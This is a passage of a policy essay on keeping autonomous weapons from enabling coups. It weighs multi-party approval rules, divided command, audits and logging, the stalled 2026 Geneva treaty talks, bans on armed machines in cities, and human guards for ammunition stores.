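Requiring two of three approvals makes lawful orders more reliable but stops few unlawful ones. Requiring all three stops most unlawful orders but also blocks about one lawful order in seven. An army could accept that failure rate when it wants to send armed machines into its own cities, but hardly when responding to an incoming missile.

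The figures depend on the officials' independence. If the president can dismiss anyone who refuses, he needs to try only two or three people for each post, on average, to find one who agrees. Three approvers whom he appoints and can dismiss are therefore no more of a check than one. It would be safer if one approver came from the executive, one from the courts and one from the opposition.

Shulman compares this with American election supervision, where both main parties must have representatives. However, the Federal Election Commission has often deadlocked, because it has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most decisions take four votes. Deadlock over the rules for an army's machines could do more harm than deadlock over a campaign advertisement, since known mistakes could go uncorrected for months and a government under pressure might then abandon the whole system.

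The methods of dividing control differ in what they cost an army. The delays below are rough guesses.

| Method | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Slower buying and testing, little delay in battle | More companies know how the weapons work |
| Separate chains of command | Minutes or hours when forces have to act together | More headquarters know the plan |
| Several approvals for use at home | Minutes with approvers on duty, longer if a court has to meet | The approvers and their staff know the plan |
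| Cross-party audit | Weeks or months before a new model enters service | Auditors from each party see the model and its training |
| Supermajority approval of the machines' rules | Months for each change | Legislators know the rules, and perhaps the public does too |

An enemy who knew what a machine would refuse to do could exploit those limits, for example by moving ammunition in ambulances. Forethought proposes that several trusted bodies see the full document describing how a military model should behave, while the public gets a version with the sensitive parts removed. The rules that matter most for preventing a coup could probably stay public, since a foreign army gains little from knowing that a country's robots won't arrest its legislators.

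Audits before deployment wouldn't show what a government did with the machines afterwards. Forethought's policy ideas include requiring the government to log its use of AI and preserve the logs as official records. Software would flag suspicious activity to a congressional committee or a special court. Using AI leaves far more records than a private conversation between two generals, but the logs only help if someone outside the executive can read them and has the power to act.

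The most serious objection to these safeguards is that they slow an army down. A country that needs three signatures to use its robot soldiers may lose a war to one that needs none, and a democracy that loses a war may not remain a democracy. Forethought accepts this and prefers safeguards that reduce military strength only slightly. The best way to do that is to apply most of the approval requirements to domestic use. A machine could fire on the frontier under ordinary military command but would need several approvals to operate in the capital. A president could still claim that the capital was under attack, so an emergency exception would have to expire within hours unless the other approvers renewed it.

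Separate commands also increase the risk of civil war, since each faction in a political crisis might have its own machines. That risk may be worth accepting, because an officer who controls a tenth of the machines will be more hesitant to attempt a coup if the rest might oppose him. Designers therefore shouldn't build the rest to stand idle in a crisis.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards but argues that they would still help. Some leaders would seize power only if an easy chance appeared, and divided control makes such a chance less likely. Removing the safeguards would also take power away from other people, who would have reason to resist. This argument is convincing for a president who still faces rivals, but not for a dictator whose relatives run every service and whose friends own every supplier, because control is no longer divided.

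Even in a democracy, a safeguard that exists only as a policy, like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, is weak. Forethought suggests that Congress put stronger rules into the defence bill it has to pass every year. A president would then need new legislation to remove those rules lawfully.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 an expert group adopted a report that the United States and Russia had greatly weakened. In November, the convention's 128 states met in Geneva but failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty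 mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how states dropped a commitment to negotiate a binding protocol. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate one by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to do it in one year. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". The draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two on Saturday morning, but Russia objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

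The majority could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997 after the convention had failed to ban them. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but most of the world stopped using the mines. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states later left because they feared Russia, so a ban may fail in the countries where armies most want the weapon.

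A treaty might also do little to protect people who fear their own government. The Geneva talks are about the law of war, and the convention they are held under excludes riots and similar disturbances. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it on crowds. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same gap, and so might not stop a ruler who mainly wanted the machines for use at home.

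Some people, including the essayist Kyle Bogosian, oppose a ban altogether, and there are good reasons to agree with them. Machines can keep soldiers out of danger, as the Ukrainian supply robots do, and a machine that doesn't panic or want revenge may kill fewer civilians. A small country with a large neighbor might need autonomous weapons to make up for having few soldiers, particularly if the enemy jams its radio links. A ban would also mostly restrain governments that keep their promises. O'Keefe and colleagues are similarly doubtful about keeping AI agents out of government entirely, partly because foreign rivals might not do the same.

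Supporters can reply that a ban could allow weapons that shoot down missiles and forbid those that target people. That answers the point about missile defence but not the one about the small country, which might want those forbidden weapons to stop an invading infantry division.

A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, because the only difference between a remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may be software. Inspectors could count armed machines, see where an army kept them and check how many human operators it had trained. A treaty that limited those numbers would be easier to verify than one that banned a kind of software. But a country with millions of civilian robots could stay within its limit until it decided to arm them.

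A treaty on robot soldiers would bind a ruler who needs trade, loans or allies and expects other governments to punish him for breaking it. It would hardly restrain a ruler who controls his own state and has decided to do without trade, loans and allies, but it might still make the robots harder for him to get if the countries that manufacture them refused to sell.

### Keeping armed machines off the streets

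In 2025 Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons threaten human rights in policing as well as in war, including the rights to life and peaceful assembly. A country could respond by banning the use of such weapons against people on its own territory. It would not need to wait for its rivals to do the same, because the ban would not weaken it against a foreign army that stayed outside its borders.

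Citizens could also help enforce this rule. If the law forbade all armed machines on city streets, anybody could show that the government had broken it by photographing one. People wouldn't have to argue about how autonomous the machine was, which would be hard to settle because few people can tell what software a drone is running. The photograph would also be a clear sign of a coup to judges, soldiers and other officials who were unsure whether one had begun.

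The bar would therefore have to cover remotely operated weapons too. Otherwise a ruler could comply with the law by having fifty loyal operators control the weapons from a guarded building. But a complete bar would forbid robots like the one Dallas police used to kill a gunman, and would leave a government like Haiti's with few ways to fight gangs that outgun its police. A country could allow exceptions with a judge's approval, each limited to one named target and a few hours. But a ruler could stretch any exception, and governments have often described protesters as terrorists.

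A law keeping army machines away from the capital could also fail because machines stationed on a frontier 200 kilometres away could drive to the capital in a few hours. Software that confined them to the frontier would help only if the ruler couldn't change it. If the law covered only the army, he could use police machines instead. A ruler who already controlled the courts and the press could ignore the law altogether, although he would have to do so openly.

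### Keeping some human soldiers

A law could also require a minimum share of human troops, but a ruler could obey it and still put the soldiers where they couldn't check his power. If an army had 100,000 posts and the law reserved 30 per cent for people, he could assign all 30,000 to distant barracks, kitchens and military bands, and leave machines in charge of the capital.

Where humans serve in an automated army matters more than how many there are. The law might require humans to command every unit near the capital, guard the ammunition stores and issue the ammunition. A few hundred people controlling the ammunition could be a stronger check than 30,000 infantry on a remote border. Gaddafi controlled his army's ammunition in the same way, but to protect himself.

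Human troops cost money and may slow an army down. It would also be hard to justify sending people to die in battle so that they can restrain their own government. But guarding ammunition is fairly safe in peacetime, and in a war the government could release ammunition to the front in advance and keep the human guards for stores near the cities.

A ruler might also fill the guard posts with his own supporters, as dictators have done with human armies. To make this harder, a country could choose guards from every region by lottery, much as courts choose juries, and have them serve short terms. The ruler would then find it hard to predict which guards would be on duty when he needed them, or to promise them a career.

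None of this would stop a ruler who had already abolished the lottery. But unlike a contract clause or a rule in a machine's software, the guards are armed and can object when somebody comes to replace them. That also makes them dangerous, because they could try to block lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. They would need limits, such as small units, separate commanders and no authority over the machines.
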